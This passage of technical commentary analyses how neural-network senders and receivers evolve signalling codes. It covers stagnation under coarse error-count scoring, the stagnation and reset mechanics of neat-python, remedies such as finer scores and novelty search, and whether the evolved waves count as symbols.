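Lotito and colleagues test each of 20 senders with each of 20 receivers, which takes 400 pairings per generation. If each sender met only five randomly chosen receivers, there would be 100 pairings, but a sender with just one suitable partner would have a one in four chance of meeting it. Testing every pair is practical at this size, but with 1,000 networks on each side it would take a million pairings.

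The other drawback of best-partner scoring is that it doesn't favour the majority code, so the population may not settle on one. In the example with a common and a rare object, best-partner scoring removes the guessers, but if half the senders and half the receivers still use each code, a random pair succeeds only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent in a population of guessers.

Panait and colleagues note that relative overgeneralisation favours robustness, which in some problems may matter more than finding the best pair. In a language, robustness would mean being able to communicate with many partners. One could therefore score each network by its result with its best partner until good pairs exist, and then by its average across partners, to spread the majority code. If one object appears 80 per cent of the time, the switch would have to wait until more than 80 per cent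 of the population shared a code; otherwise guessers could return. Lotito and colleagues' program stops at the first perfect pair, so it never reaches the stage where averaging would be useful.

### From strategies to networks

*Robustness in Signaling Games* (2007) shows that the basic results of the replicator dynamics also hold for several other evolutionary dynamics, so partial pooling is not specific to the replicator equation. But Lotito and colleagues' system differs from the theory in more than how fast strategies spread.

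Best-partner scoring removes what keeps the mixed three-object population stable. Sender C can still score ⅔ with Receiver A, and Receiver C can score ⅔ with Sender B, so both match the natives' best scores. If both newcomers appear in the same generation, they score 1 together however rare they are. The population still has to produce both at once, or keep one by luck until the other appears. The theory explains how ambiguity could persist in a population with average scoring, but it can't by itself explain why Lotito and colleagues' runs fail.

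Mutation also works differently in networks. In Huttegger and colleagues' model, a mutant adopts any strategy with equal probability. A mutation in either model can change several signals at once, but in a network the changes are linked. For example, the signals of the one-neuron sigmoid sender described earlier were crowded together until a change of bias spread them out. The sender then used for objects 4 and 5 the signals (0.73 and 0.88) it had used for objects 1 and 2, so a receiver that had correctly learned the old meanings would misread both.

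Linked changes can also help a pair escape a partly shared code. A linear regression pair whose weights multiply to 4.4 answers 4 to both object 4 and object 5. A slight increase in either weight corrects the answer to object 5 without affecting the others, whereas escaping partial pooling in Lewis's game requires both the sender and the receiver to change. One change is enough here because the sender already gives the two objects different signals, which only the receiver's rounding merges.

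A pair that gets every answer wrong can be easy to improve. In the two-object game, a sender and receiver with opposite codes score 0, and any change of strategy by either one raises the score. A regression pair with weights of −1 and 5 also gets every object wrong, but no small change to either weight corrects any of them.

Finally, a sender on a continuous channel always has unused signals. By Pawlowitsch's second condition, a code should then be hard to keep stable if no receiver names some object. But her argument assumes that receivers can give an unused signal a new meaning without changing their other answers. A one-neuron regression receiver can't do this, because its weight and bias determine its answer to every wave, including those no sender has produced.

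## Why the search stagnates

Even when the networks are capable of a perfect code, evolution can stall because the score no longer distinguishes better pairs from worse ones. With five objects, the error count can take only six values. In the simplest regression pair, the answer for object *i* is the product of the two weights times *i*/5. Object 1 comes out right if the product is between 2.5 and 7.5, and object 5 only if it is between 4.5 and 5.5. Outside the wider range, every answer is wrong, so all pairs get the same score however far they are from a working code.

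| Product of weights | Receiver's output for objects 1 to 5 | Error count | Sum of squared distances from the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 5 | 495 |
| 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 | 55 |
| 8 | 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4, 8 | 5 | 19.8 |
| 6 | 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8, 6 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared distance falls at every step, but the error count is the same in the first three rows. On such a *plateau*, selection doesn't favor mutations in the right direction over those in the wrong direction, so the weights drift.

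Drift is slow. The third output of the classification receiver described earlier should have a bias of about −9. If that bias is set to −20 instead, the receiver fails on object 3 until the bias rises above −10. If each mutation moves the bias by about 0.5 in a random direction, it typically takes about 400 mutations to drift ten units, and the drift may well be in the wrong direction.

A plateau is harder to leave if both networks have to change. Suppose that a sender needs one particular mutation and a receiver needs another, that neither helps alone, and that each disappears after one generation unless it meets the other. With 20 new networks on each side per generation, the average wait is:

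| Chance that a new network has the right mutation | If only the sender must change | If both must change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5 generations | 30 generations |
| 0.1% | 50 generations | 2,550 generations |

If mutations are ten times rarer, a single change takes about nine times longer to appear, but a matching pair takes about 85 times longer. The real wait for a pair can be shorter, because a harmless change may survive until a matching one appears.

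Small populations also lose the variety from which such partners could come. In the standard breeding scheme of neat-python, the library behind the five-object experiment, only the best fifth of each species become parents, so a single species of 20 networks has four parents. The library ranks networks by score alone, so when more than four share the top score, their order in a list decides which ones breed. If that order is effectively random, every copy of a given weight descends from the same network after about six generations on average. Mutation keeps adding small differences, but an alternative code that was present at the start may be gone. Several species would preserve more variety, but a population of 20 has little room for them.

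### What happens after 50 generations

Lotito and colleagues write that each population is "randomly reset" after 50 generations without improvement, which would end long periods of drift. But the library's mechanism works differently and, with the settings they list, would never reset a population.

Neat-python checks for stagnation in each species rather than in the whole population. It marks a species as stagnant if the species has gone too long without exceeding its own fitness record. By default, a species' fitness is the average score of its members. The breeding code then removes the stagnant species and divides the places in the next generation among the others. The program creates a new random population only if no species is left, according to neat-python's *Source code for population* and an older copy with the same title.

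A setting called *species elitism* can prevent this. Neat-python's *Configuration file description* explains that it protects a chosen number of the fittest species from removal, however long they have stagnated, mainly to avoid total extinction. Lotito and colleagues set it to 1, so one species always survives and the condition for a reset is never met. They also switched on the option to reset after extinction, but it has no effect while a species remains. Lotito and colleagues wrote their own coevolution program around the library, and it may contain a separate reset that works as they describe. If they relied on the library's reset, no population ever restarted.

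How to interpret the long runs depends on whether they include true resets. With true resets, an unsuccessful attempt at five objects lasts 50 to 250 generations, so a run of 10,000 generations contains 40 to 200 attempts, and twenty failed runs would be at least 800 failed attempts. Without resets, they are 20 long attempts, and a slow success may result from thousands of generations of drift.

Removing stagnant species can also eliminate the best sender. Suppose that one species contains the only sender with a score of −1 but averages −3, while another averages −2.5 and has no sender above −2. If both stagnate, the default rule keeps the second species and removes the first, along with the best sender. The library copies a species' best member unchanged into the next generation only if the species survives.

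If resets do occur through the library, they need not occur on both sides at once, because each population checks only its own species. The receivers could keep their half of the code while the senders start again, which can be an advantage. For example, if the receivers have a weight of 5 and no bias, a new sender without a bias needs a weight between 0.9 and 1.1. If new weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 20 new senders falls in that range. But replacing the senders cannot correct a fault in the receivers, such as when none of them ever outputs 5. Resetting both sides removes the fault wherever it is, but also discards any half that worked.

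### Five objects on a limited channel

Limited classification with five objects produced no error-free pair within 10,000 generations, even without noise. The channel can't be the cause, because even very small networks can implement a perfect code. The one-neuron sender with a bias of −0.6 emits constant signals of 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. A classification receiver can decode them with the same nearest-signal rule as before, using a slope of 2*c* and a bias of −*c*² for each signal *c*. None of its outputs is high enough to cause a tie.

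This receiver is hard to find. When the signals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the bias of output 2 can be off by up to 1 in either direction before the pair makes a mistake. With the limited signals, the margin is only 0.022, the square of the gap between the first two signals. Multiplying all the slopes and biases by nine widens the margin to 0.2, but much larger factors would push some outputs so close to 1 that they tie. The five slopes must still be in the right order, as on the unlimited channel, and the biases must be set several times more precisely.

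### The referential game

Lotito and colleagues' version of the task with three yes-or-no properties is a *referential game*, in which the receiver has to pick the same object as the sender. Each property, or feature, is 0 or 1, so there are eight possible objects. Sender and receiver have the same list of objects in the same order, and the receiver answers with a position in the list. The score is again the error count.

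The lists had three, five or eight objects. For the two shorter lists, Lotito and colleagues drew the objects at random once and used the same ones in all 20 runs of a setting.

| Objects | Unlimited channel, regression and classification | Limited channel, regression and classification |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% success | No solution |
| 5 | 100% success | No solution |
| 8 | No solution | No solution |

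Classification with eight objects fails on an unlimited channel because the search doesn't find a perfect code, although one exists. If the features are *a*, *b* and *c*, a single sender neuron can emit 4*a* + 2*b* + *c*, which gives each object its own level from 0 to 7. A classification receiver can attach any answer to any level, so a perfect code exists whatever the order of the list. But the receiver needs eight slopes in the right order, and random slopes have that order one time in 40,320.

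For regression, the answer depends on the order of the list. If the objects are in binary counting order, from 000 to 111, the receiver only has to add 1 to the signal. But if the neurons that evolution adds use the same function as the original ones, every neuron in an unlimited regression pair is linear, so adding neurons cannot help with an order that doesn't fit a weighted sum.

When four objects share one feature and cover all the combinations of the other two, a linear pair's outputs for 00 and 11 always add up to the same total as its outputs for 01 and 10. If the right answers are 1 and 2 for 00 and 11, and 4 and 5 for 01 and 10, the totals should be 3 and 9. Rounding allows each output to be off by less than 0.5, which is too little to make up the difference of 6. The difficulty is the same as in XOR, the task that Stanley and Miikkulainen used to test NEAT, and solving it takes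 a nonlinear neuron.

With all eight objects, the positions of any two opposite objects, such as 000 and 111, must add up to 9. Only two basic orders meet this and the other requirements of a weighted sum. Each has 48 versions, made by exchanging features or swapping their zeros and ones, so 96 of the 40,320 possible orders work. If the list was in counting order, regression failed to find a code that existed. If the order was random, there was only one chance in 420 that a linear pair could solve the task. Lotito and colleagues don't give the order, so their result with regression doesn't show whether capacity or search caused the failure.

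The same argument applies to some lists of five objects. All 20 runs of a setting used the same list, so regression's perfect record with five objects may be partly due to a favourable list.

The strangest result is the failure with three objects on a limited channel. A neuron with three input weights and a bias can produce any chosen set of sums for three different objects, so it can always send 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for objects 1, 2 and 3. A regression receiver with a weight of 4 then identifies every object correctly. Yet no run found such a pair. The sender has only two more input weights than in the task with numbered objects, which was easy. That seems too small a change to explain why every run failed, so something else in the set-up may have contributed.

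### Larger networks and more objects

The five-object experiment is tiny, and a larger population and a finer score might prevent stagnation. Sirota (2019), in *Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks for Emergent Communication*, tried evolution on a much larger referential game. It had 463 objects, such as a dog and a sailboat, each described by 574 yes-or-no properties. The sender saw one object and sent a message of up to two or up to five symbols from a set of 60. The receiver then had to pick out the object from among it and four others, so a blind guess was right 20 per cent of the time.

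Sirota bred each sender and receiver as a pair and kept their offspring together, so neither could lose its partner. Every offspring received small random changes to all of the roughly 48,000 weights in each network. With two-symbol messages, the best 60 of 2,000 pairs reproduced in each generation, and with five-symbol messages, the best 40 of 1,000 did. After 1,000 generations, Sirota tested the best pair from each run on objects not used in its evolution.

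The table gives the average percentage success over ten runs and the spread between runs. Some networks were *gated recurrent units* (GRUs), a standard design with built-in control over what the network remembers. The others started with a random design. The gradient-trained pair comes from a 2018 study by Lazaridou and colleagues.

| Networks | Up to two symbols | Up to five symbols |
|---|---|---|
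| GRU, fixed wiring | 55.9 ± 4.2 | 53.9 ± 3.3 |
| GRU, evolving wiring | 52.5 ± 2.8 | 51.4 ± 4.4 |
| Random design, fixed wiring | 50.2 ± 10.6 | 48.0 ± 6.5 |
| Random design, evolving wiring | 55.2 ± 3.6 | 49.8 ± 5.3 |
| Gradient-trained pair | 74.2 | 76.8 |

Evolution did far better than chance but about 20 percentage points worse than gradient descent. Sirota admits that the comparison is flawed. The figures for gradient descent come from a single best pair, while those for evolution are averages. The 2018 study also doesn't report how it divided the objects between training and testing, or how much computing it used. Even so, the spread between the GRU runs was about four points, so choosing the best of them is unlikely to close the gap.

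Longer messages could carry more information, but the evolved pairs did slightly worse with them. This may be because Sirota used a smaller population with longer messages to keep the computing time similar. Runs took 30 to 65 days of processor time on average, depending on the design and message length.

In this game, the score is much finer than a count of five objects, because a pair normally played 300 rounds per generation and could get any of 301 scores. But the rounds were a random sample, and the score of a pair with a true success rate of 50 per cent would vary by about 3 percentage points from one sample to the next. Sampling noise therefore hides small improvements, whereas a coarser score would hide them by giving different pairs the same result. Every 40 generations Sirota used 3,000 rounds, which reduces the error to about 0.9 points. The final scores don't show whether evolution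 had stalled after 1,000 generations or was still making slow progress.

In more recent work with small networks, Nunley evolved 83 numbers per network in populations of 30, and about 95 per cent of the runs also ended with high but imperfect survival. Both agents in a pair used the same network, so a mismatch between separately evolved halves can't explain those failures. But each run lasted only 150 generations, so some may have ended too soon. The many short runs acted like restarts, and they produced one perfect network for every 18 runs, or about 2,700 generations.

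### Making the score finer

The most direct remedy for a plateau is a score that can improve while the answers are still wrong. In the regression example, squared distance ranks a product of 8 above one of 20, while the error count treats them the same. For classification, a program could use the probability that the receiver assigns to the right object. Stanley and Miikkulainen succeeded with XOR using a distance-based score, but they didn't compare it with a count of mistakes. The case for using such a score in signalling therefore rests more on arithmetic than on experiments.

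Distance can also mislead. A pair that gets four objects right but answers 10 for object 5 has a squared distance of 25, while a receiver that always answers 3 gets four objects wrong but has a squared distance of only 10. Ranking pairs by error count first, and using distance only to break ties, can avoid this. Partial progress would then count on a plateau, but a pair with fewer correct answers could never rank above one with more. Where the objects have no natural order, the distance between their numbers is meaningless, and only the version based on probabilities makes sense.

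### Adding objects one at a time

A program could also begin with two objects and add another whenever a sender and receiver make no mistakes together. For a classification receiver, this divides a hard search into easier ones. Suppose the signals equal the objects' numbers and the receiver already handles objects 1 to 4 with the slopes 2, 4, 6 and 8. To add object 5, it only needs a fifth output that wins when the signal is 5 and loses when the signal is lower. A slope of 10 and a bias of −25 would work, and the first four outputs can stay as they are. Evolution then has to find two numbers at each stage instead of ten at once.

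Expanding the vocabulary from four objects to five would disturb every existing signal, because each input depends on the size of the vocabulary. The input for object 4, for example, would fall from 1 to 0.8. Fixing the inputs in advance avoids this problem, as Lotito and colleagues did when they evolved sender-receiver pairs on some of ten numbered objects.

Robotics researchers often make tasks harder in stages. *Novelty-Driven Cooperative Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2017) notes that several studies of coevolved robot teams relied on this to get results in a reasonable time, and suggests that they may have needed it because coevolution tends to settle on poor solutions. This is indirect evidence at best. The two studies of predators that learned to hunt and choose mates disagreed about which task should come first, but a growing vocabulary differs because each stage contains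 all the earlier ones.

### Protecting new wiring and keeping more networks

Sirota attributes the weak results of evolving wiring partly to the lack of NEAT's protection for new structures. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Evolving the wiring lowered the GRU's average success with both message lengths but raised the random design's. Sirota found all these differences significant, but the test treated every round of the game as independent and ignored the variation between runs, as Sirota acknowledges. When standard errors are based on that variation, the GRU's loss with two-symbol messages is about twice its standard error, and the other differences are smaller relative to theirs.

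Lotito and colleagues used NEAT, which protects new network structures but not new signaling codes, and their searches still stagnated. Larger populations may therefore help more than better protection.

Luke, Sullivan and Abidi (2011), in *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution*, provide some evidence on what to cut to make room for more tests per individual. They gave each run a million tests and divided each problem's 100 variables among 2 to 100 populations. In two of the problems, the score was the median or the minimum of all the variables, so improving one variable often didn't raise the score until it crossed a threshold. In one experiment, they doubled the number of tests per individual and compensated by halving either the number of generations or the size of the populations. Halving the generations always worked at least as well as halving the population size,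 though the extra tests rarely helped much.

This suggests keeping the population large when the number of tests is fixed. Lotito and colleagues' 400 tests per generation would allow 100 senders and 100 receivers with four partners each. But a sender with only one suitable partner would then have a 4 per cent chance of meeting it, whereas now it always does. The median and minimum problems are also easier than signalling, because improving one variable in them never lowers the score, while moving one signal can spoil another.

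### Rewarding new behaviour

*Novelty search* avoids the plateau by rewarding individuals for behaving differently from earlier ones. An individual's novelty is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the individual's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of past behaviours. As a population fills one region of possible behaviours, novelty there falls, and selection favours individuals whose behaviour lies outside it.

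Gomes and colleagues combined novelty with ordinary fitness in cooperative coevolution. They compared rewarding the novelty of the whole team's behaviour, the novelty of each agent's behaviour, and a mixture of both. In three simulated tasks (catching prey, exploring with several vehicles, and herding), team novelty worked best and clearly outperformed coevolution driven by fitness alone. They also found that scoring individuals by their result with the best of several partners often became ineffective with more than two populations. The five-object task has only two populations, so it lacks one of the conditions under which novelty had the greatest advantage.

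A signalling experiment would first have to define a pair's behaviour. The list of the receiver's answers is a more suitable definition than the complete waves, because on an unlimited channel a sender could be novel forever by making its signals larger. Gomes and colleagues warn that too detailed a description can lead evolution into irrelevant behaviours. A pair that answers 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 for objects 1 to 5 gets every object wrong but already separates all five, and it would be rewarded for being the first to give those answers.

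If answers are limited to the numbers 1 to 5, there are 3,125 such lists, and exactly one is perfect. A search that kept finding new lists could try every one its networks can produce. With eight objects there are nearly 17 million lists, about four times the number of pairs that Lotito and colleagues' program tests in a full run. Searching for novelty could therefore help get past a plateau when the vocabulary is small, but with a larger one the search would still need the error count to select which new behaviours to keep.

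## Whether the evolved signals are symbols

When a run succeeds, the sender has a separate signal for every object and the receiver gives the right answer to each. Lotito and colleagues conclude that the agents have come to share "a dictionary of symbols". This follows from their definition of a symbol as an agreed representation of an object, since the pair agrees on a signal for every object.

However, they also present the experiment as a step towards explaining how symbolic communication arose from simpler forms, which requires a stricter distinction. Cangelosi, in *Evolution of Communication and Language Using Signals, Symbols, and Words* (2001), traces this distinction to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. An *icon* physically resembles the thing it refers to, an *index* occurs together with it in time or space, and a *symbol* refers to it by social convention. A picture of a horse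 is an icon, hoofprints are an index, and the word "horse" is a symbol. A wave that gets higher as the object's number increases resembles that number much as a bar on a chart resembles a quantity, so it could be closer to an icon than a symbol, however well sender and receiver agree on it.

### Objects that played no part in evolution

This is a serious possibility because a regression pair can succeed by relaying the object's number as the height of a wave.

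Lotito and colleagues evolved sender-receiver pairs on three, five or seven of ten numbered objects, then counted how many of the ten the best pair could communicate. The table gives averages over 20 runs, and a dash means that no error-free pair evolved.

| Setting | Evolved on 3 | Evolved on 5 | Evolved on 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, unlimited | 4.75 ± 2.4 | 7.90 ± 1.7 | 9.20 ± 1.2 |
| Regression, limited | 3.15 ± 0.5 | 5.10 ± 0.3 | 7.30 ± 0.5 |
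| Classification, unlimited | 3.15 ± 0.4 | 5.00 ± 0.0 | – |
| Classification, limited | 3.00 ± 0.0 | – | – |

Unlimited regression pairs got 1.75 out of seven unseen objects right, 2.9 out of five, and 2.2 out of three. Classification pairs got almost none right, fewer than random guessing among ten answers would have.

Whether a pair succeeds with unseen objects suggests whether it uses a continuous scale or an arbitrary list. Someone who has learned to read a ruler up to five centimetres can also read it at six, but someone who has learned the words for one to five in a foreign language can't work out the word for six from those five.

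The regression results are roughly what we would expect if the receiver's answer were the object's number multiplied by a slightly inaccurate factor. If each run used the lowest-numbered objects, and the factor was equally likely to lie anywhere in the range that gets those objects right, pairs evolved on three, five and seven objects would communicate an average of 6.3, 8.2 and 9.4 of the ten objects. The measured results for five and seven are close to this. Three objects leave more room for error, especially if the networks also have biases. For example, a pair whose outputs for objects 1 to 3 are 1.3, 2.0 and 2.7 gets all three right after rounding, but the same line gives 3.4 for object 4 and 4.1 for object 5, which round to 3 and 4.

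Failure on unseen objects is weaker evidence for a list, as regression on a limited channel shows. In the one-neuron limited pair described earlier, with the sender's weight doubled to 2 to allow for ten objects, the signals for objects 1 to 5 still run from 0.12 to 0.88, and the receiver reads them all correctly. The signals for objects 6 to 10 keep rising, from 0.95 to 0.999, but the receiver's output never reaches 5.5, so it answers 5 to all of them. This pair uses a scale, yet it fails on every unseen object because the signals for those objects are crowded near the channel's upper limit.

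Even in an unlimited classification pair, the sender may use a scale while only the receiver uses a list. If the sender is linear, its signal for object 6 continues the series for objects 1 to 5, and the pair fails on object 6 only because the receiver has not evolved to give answer 6 in response to that signal.

### Shuffling the numbers

Changing the numbering for one agent would help show whether the signals form a scale or a list. With the shuffled answers described earlier, a linear regression pair would fail. Classification should take as long as before on average, because a classification receiver's outputs are interchangeable: they all start with random weights from the same distribution. If both predictions held, the speed of regression in the original task would be due to the shared order.

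In this test, the sender's inputs would still be in numerical order. A program could remove that order too by giving the sender five separate inputs, one for each object. A linear regression receiver would still need signals whose heights rise or fall steadily from object 1 to object 5. A classification receiver could use the heights in any of 120 orders, only two of which rise or fall steadily. If 20 classification runs ended with many different orders, the codes would be arbitrary in the same sense as Lewis's conventions, because another code would have worked just as well.

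Lotito and colleagues' game with three yes-or-no properties removes the numbering only from the sender's input, not from the receiver's answers. The successful senders must therefore have learned to turn combinations of properties into suitable signals, rather than just relay a number. But a linear regression pair still needed signals that followed the order of the list, so its sender had to rebuild the scale instead of copying it.

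A stricter version of the game would show the receiver the objects' properties and shuffle the objects every round. Their positions would then be useless as a code, so the receiver would have to connect each signal with the properties.

### Communication without a ready-made channel

Even an arbitrary code may be a smaller achievement than it seems. In early simulations such as Werner and Dyer's, in which females guided males with eight ready-made sounds, agents had a fixed set of signals and actions and a channel used only for communication. Fox and Bullock (2022) argue in *Nectar of the Bots* that such agents don't have to evolve a language from scratch but "simply co-ordinate on an appropriate lexicon".

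The objection applies only partly to Lotito and colleagues' agents. Their senders have no fixed set of signals, so they have to evolve both the waves and their meanings. But the experiment gives the agents a dedicated channel, fixed roles and a set time for each message. The receiver's only input is the signal, so it never has to discover that another agent's behaviour is worth attending to.

Quinn, in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (2001), explains that a simulation with a channel reserved for signals excludes one way communication may have begun. A signal and its response are useless without each other, but in nature one of them may already exist for another reason. For example, males of one water mite species court females by vibrating their legs in the water. One explanation is that females already responded to vibrations to find prey.

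Quinn therefore evolved simulated wheeled robots that had only proximity sensors, with a range of just under five centimetres. Two robots started near each other, facing in various directions, and had ten seconds to move 25 centimetres together without colliding or losing contact. Neither could sense which way the other was facing, and they had no compass or landmarks, so they needed some way to agree on a direction. Each robot in a population of 180 had 90 trials with different partners, and both robots in a trial got the same score. After 2,000 generations, the robots had solved the task in 27 of 30 runs.

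In the run that Quinn analysed, both robots start by turning on the spot. Whichever robot faces its partner first moves close to it and rocks back and forth. When the second robot has also turned far enough, it backs away and the first one follows. Coming close therefore serves as a signal that makes the other robot take the lead.

Quinn then removed every part of the evolved network that had no function, which left four neurons and two of the eight sensors. If the robot's side sensor stays at or near its maximum for three time steps, a neuron fires and starts the reversal. If a front sensor responds before that happens, the robot moves forward and so produces the signal itself. Nothing in the network corresponds to a word for "leader" or "follower".

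The signal and the response both grew out of behaviour with other uses. The robots first evolved to drive straight ahead, and then to avoid collisions, which often left two robots stuck face to face. At about generation 110, some robots began to back away after being close to another for a while. Their partners, no longer blocked, drove forward again and followed them. Only later did the robots evolve ways to trigger this response at the start of a trial.

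It took more than another thousand generations for the complete routine to form.

It is less clear that the robots were communicating about anything. Fox and Bullock note that the task involves only what the robots sense at that moment, so they may only have been coordinating. In *The origins of communication revisited*, Arranz, Noble and Silverman evolved similar behaviour on a similar task with a completely different kind of agent, but they also found it unclear whether this was genuine communication.

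### Communicating a location

Fox and Bullock describe an experiment by Williams, Beer and Gasser (2008) in which one agent had to inform another about something out of its reach. A sender and a receiver, each with a five-neuron CTRNN, moved around a ring and could sense each other only at close range. The sender had the location of a target, and the receiver had to get there. When both could move freely, the sender pushed and pulled the receiver to the target or waited beside it.

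Williams and colleagues then confined the sender to a quarter of the ring and placed the target at one of four locations outside it. The agents evolved a distinct pattern of movement for each location but could communicate little about locations in between. Williams and colleagues called this system symbolic and compared the patterns to words. With ten possible locations, the agents evolved a code that covered the whole range. The five-object experiment has a similar contrast, since failure on unseen objects suggests that the signals form a list, while success suggests that they form a scale.

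Fox and Bullock removed the fixed roles. They first evolved agents on a simpler one-way task, in which one agent guides another along a line to a target. Both agents used the same three-neuron network. With targets 0.5 to 1 unit from the origin, the best network brought the receiver to within 0.05 units of the target in 99.2 per cent of trials. The target's position determined when the sender turned back, and so changed when the two agents regained contact. The correlation between that moment and the position was −0.996, so the code was a continuous scale.

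In the two-way task, one target lay on each side of the starting point, and each agent could sense only one. Both agents had to go to the more distant target, so they had to compare what they had sensed, with no indication of which agent had sensed the right one. This was much harder, and over 20 runs the median best score was close to 0.6 out of 1. Some networks reached about 0.9, which Fox and Bullock regard as recognisable communication.

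Fox and Bullock found no separate stages of signalling, deciding and acting. The agents had at first seemed to exchange information, decide about 120 time units into the trial, and then act. But when Fox and Bullock plotted the agents' paths for many combinations of targets, the paths already depended on the right answer by about time 50. Tiny differences in movement were enough to make one agent lead and the other follow, much as with Quinn's robots. Fox and Bullock conclude that the agents' continuous influence on each other explains the behaviour better than symbols do.

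Removing the ready-made channel made the achievement more impressive but the signals less like symbols. Fox and Bullock suspect that the tasks are partly responsible, because both locations and the networks' states vary continuously. They recommend tasks about separate objects that differ in several ways. Lotito and colleagues' game with three properties is a small example, though it keeps the ready-made channel and the fixed roles.

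### What happens inside the receiver

In *Cognitive Distinctions as a Language for Cognitive Science*, Gaul and Izquierdo show that describing a network by the task it solves can be misleading. In their task, a sender on a ring passes either one post or two, then meets a receiver after the posts have disappeared. The receiver, alone, must then stop at the same arrangement the sender passed and ignore the other. Of 176 populations, 16 produced a successful network.

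Gaul and Izquierdo analysed one network and reduced its five neurons to two without changing the essential behaviour. After passing one post, the sender keeps moving fast and crosses the receiver's path three times, but after passing two, it almost stops. Contact with the sender moves the receiver's internal state towards a threshold beyond which the receiver slows down and turns round. The "message" is how close the receiver is to that threshold when the sender disappears, so it is misleading to say that the sender tells the receiver which target to find and that the receiver then identifies it.

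When the receiver is closest to the threshold, its first response to one post is the same as its first response to two. It still finds the right target, because it turns round and runs into the two posts again, and these further contacts make it move on. No single response distinguishes the targets, though an observer might say that the receiver does.

The same caution applies to the five-object task. In the simplest regression pair, two multiplications account for all of its behavior, and nothing inside the receiver stands for object 3 in particular. However, the signals are easier to pick out than in Fox and Bullock's task. Each has a beginning and an end, the sender repeats it exactly whenever it gets the same object, and the receiver's answer follows it. There is therefore good reason to call the waves signals, even if not symbols.

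### Symbols that depend on other symbols

Cangelosi adopts a stricter criterion from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, under which a symbol must refer to something in the world and also relate to other symbols, as the word "pour" relates to the names of drinks. Signals that senders and receivers share only as separate labels do not meet this criterion.

One of Cangelosi's examples closely resembles the five-object task. Simulated foragers had to eat edible mushrooms and avoid poisonous ones, but could see a mushroom's properties only from an adjacent cell. A second forager, which could see them from any distance, sent one of eight signals. In a typical run, the population came to use one signal for edible mushrooms and another for poisonous ones. Foragers with an evolved code finished with over 250 units of energy on average, compared with just over 150 without communication. Cangelosi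 classifies the code as signals rather than symbols because the two signals have no relation to each other, and by this criterion the five waves for five objects are not symbols either.

In a second simulation, foragers used two words at a time to describe six kinds of mushroom, and young foragers learned the words from their parents. Eleven of 18 runs produced a language that made all the necessary distinctions. In seven of these, one word consistently meant "approach" or "avoid" and the other indicated the kind of mushroom, rather like a verb and a noun.

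In *Modeling the evolution of communication* (1999), Cangelosi tested whether such networks could learn relations between words. The test copied experiments in which chimpanzees learned to combine "give" with solid foods and "pour" with drinks. The networks first learned names for two edible and two poisonous kinds of mushroom, and then the right verb for each. Finally, they learned names for one more edible kind and one more poisonous kind, without the verbs. Networks from seven of ten populations still produced the right verbs for the new kinds.

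This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Cangelosi taught the networks a perfect language for the test. The result therefore shows what they could learn rather than how they used the languages that had evolved. The networks may also have chosen the verb without relating it to any other word. If they had already evolved to approach all three edible kinds, they could have linked "approach" to that shared response.

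Generalising to new cases counts in favour of symbols in Cangelosi's test because it requires a rule about how words combine. In the unseen-object experiment on the five-object task, it suggests instead that the pair is reading a scale. An unlimited regression pair needs only a line that continues past the objects it evolved on. Its signals are systematically related, like the marks on a thermometer, but they don't combine to express anything new.

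Agents without a dedicated channel have come somewhat closer to combining signals. In *From embodied interaction to compositional referential communication*, Campos and Froese (2019) evolved two structurally identical agents. Only one could perceive a distant target in two-dimensional space, but the other could find it. According to Fox and Bullock, the agents' code used both the direction and the distance of the target, somewhat like a honeybee's dance.

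### Information and instructions

A signal can also have a function besides referring to something. In Nunley's experiments, where agents hear their own calls, 22 of 112 successful networks depended on hearing themselves to escape the predator. Without this feedback, their average survival score fell from 1 to 0.40, while agents that called only after reaching safety still scored 0.90. In those 22 networks, calls partly controlled the caller's own behaviour. Lotito and colleagues' senders can't use signals this way because they never receive them.

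Fox and Bullock draw on the philosopher Ruth Millikan for another difference between simple signals and language. A bee's dance indicates where nectar is and directs other bees to go there, and it can't do one without the other. A sentence such as "every triangle has three sides" gives information without calling for any particular action. In the five-object task, the wave for object 3 could equally mean "this is object 3" or "answer 3", because the receiver uses it only to give that answer.

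*Go by Its Name* (2023) describes agents that pass on a label for a target instead of instructions for reaching it, so the receiver's behaviour can vary with its surroundings. Giving the receiver a second input, indicating whether to name the object or the next one in the list, would bring the five-object task closer to this. The sender would not get this input, so it would have to use the same wave in both cases. A receiver that succeeded at both would be using the wave as information about the object rather than as an instruction to give one fixed answer.
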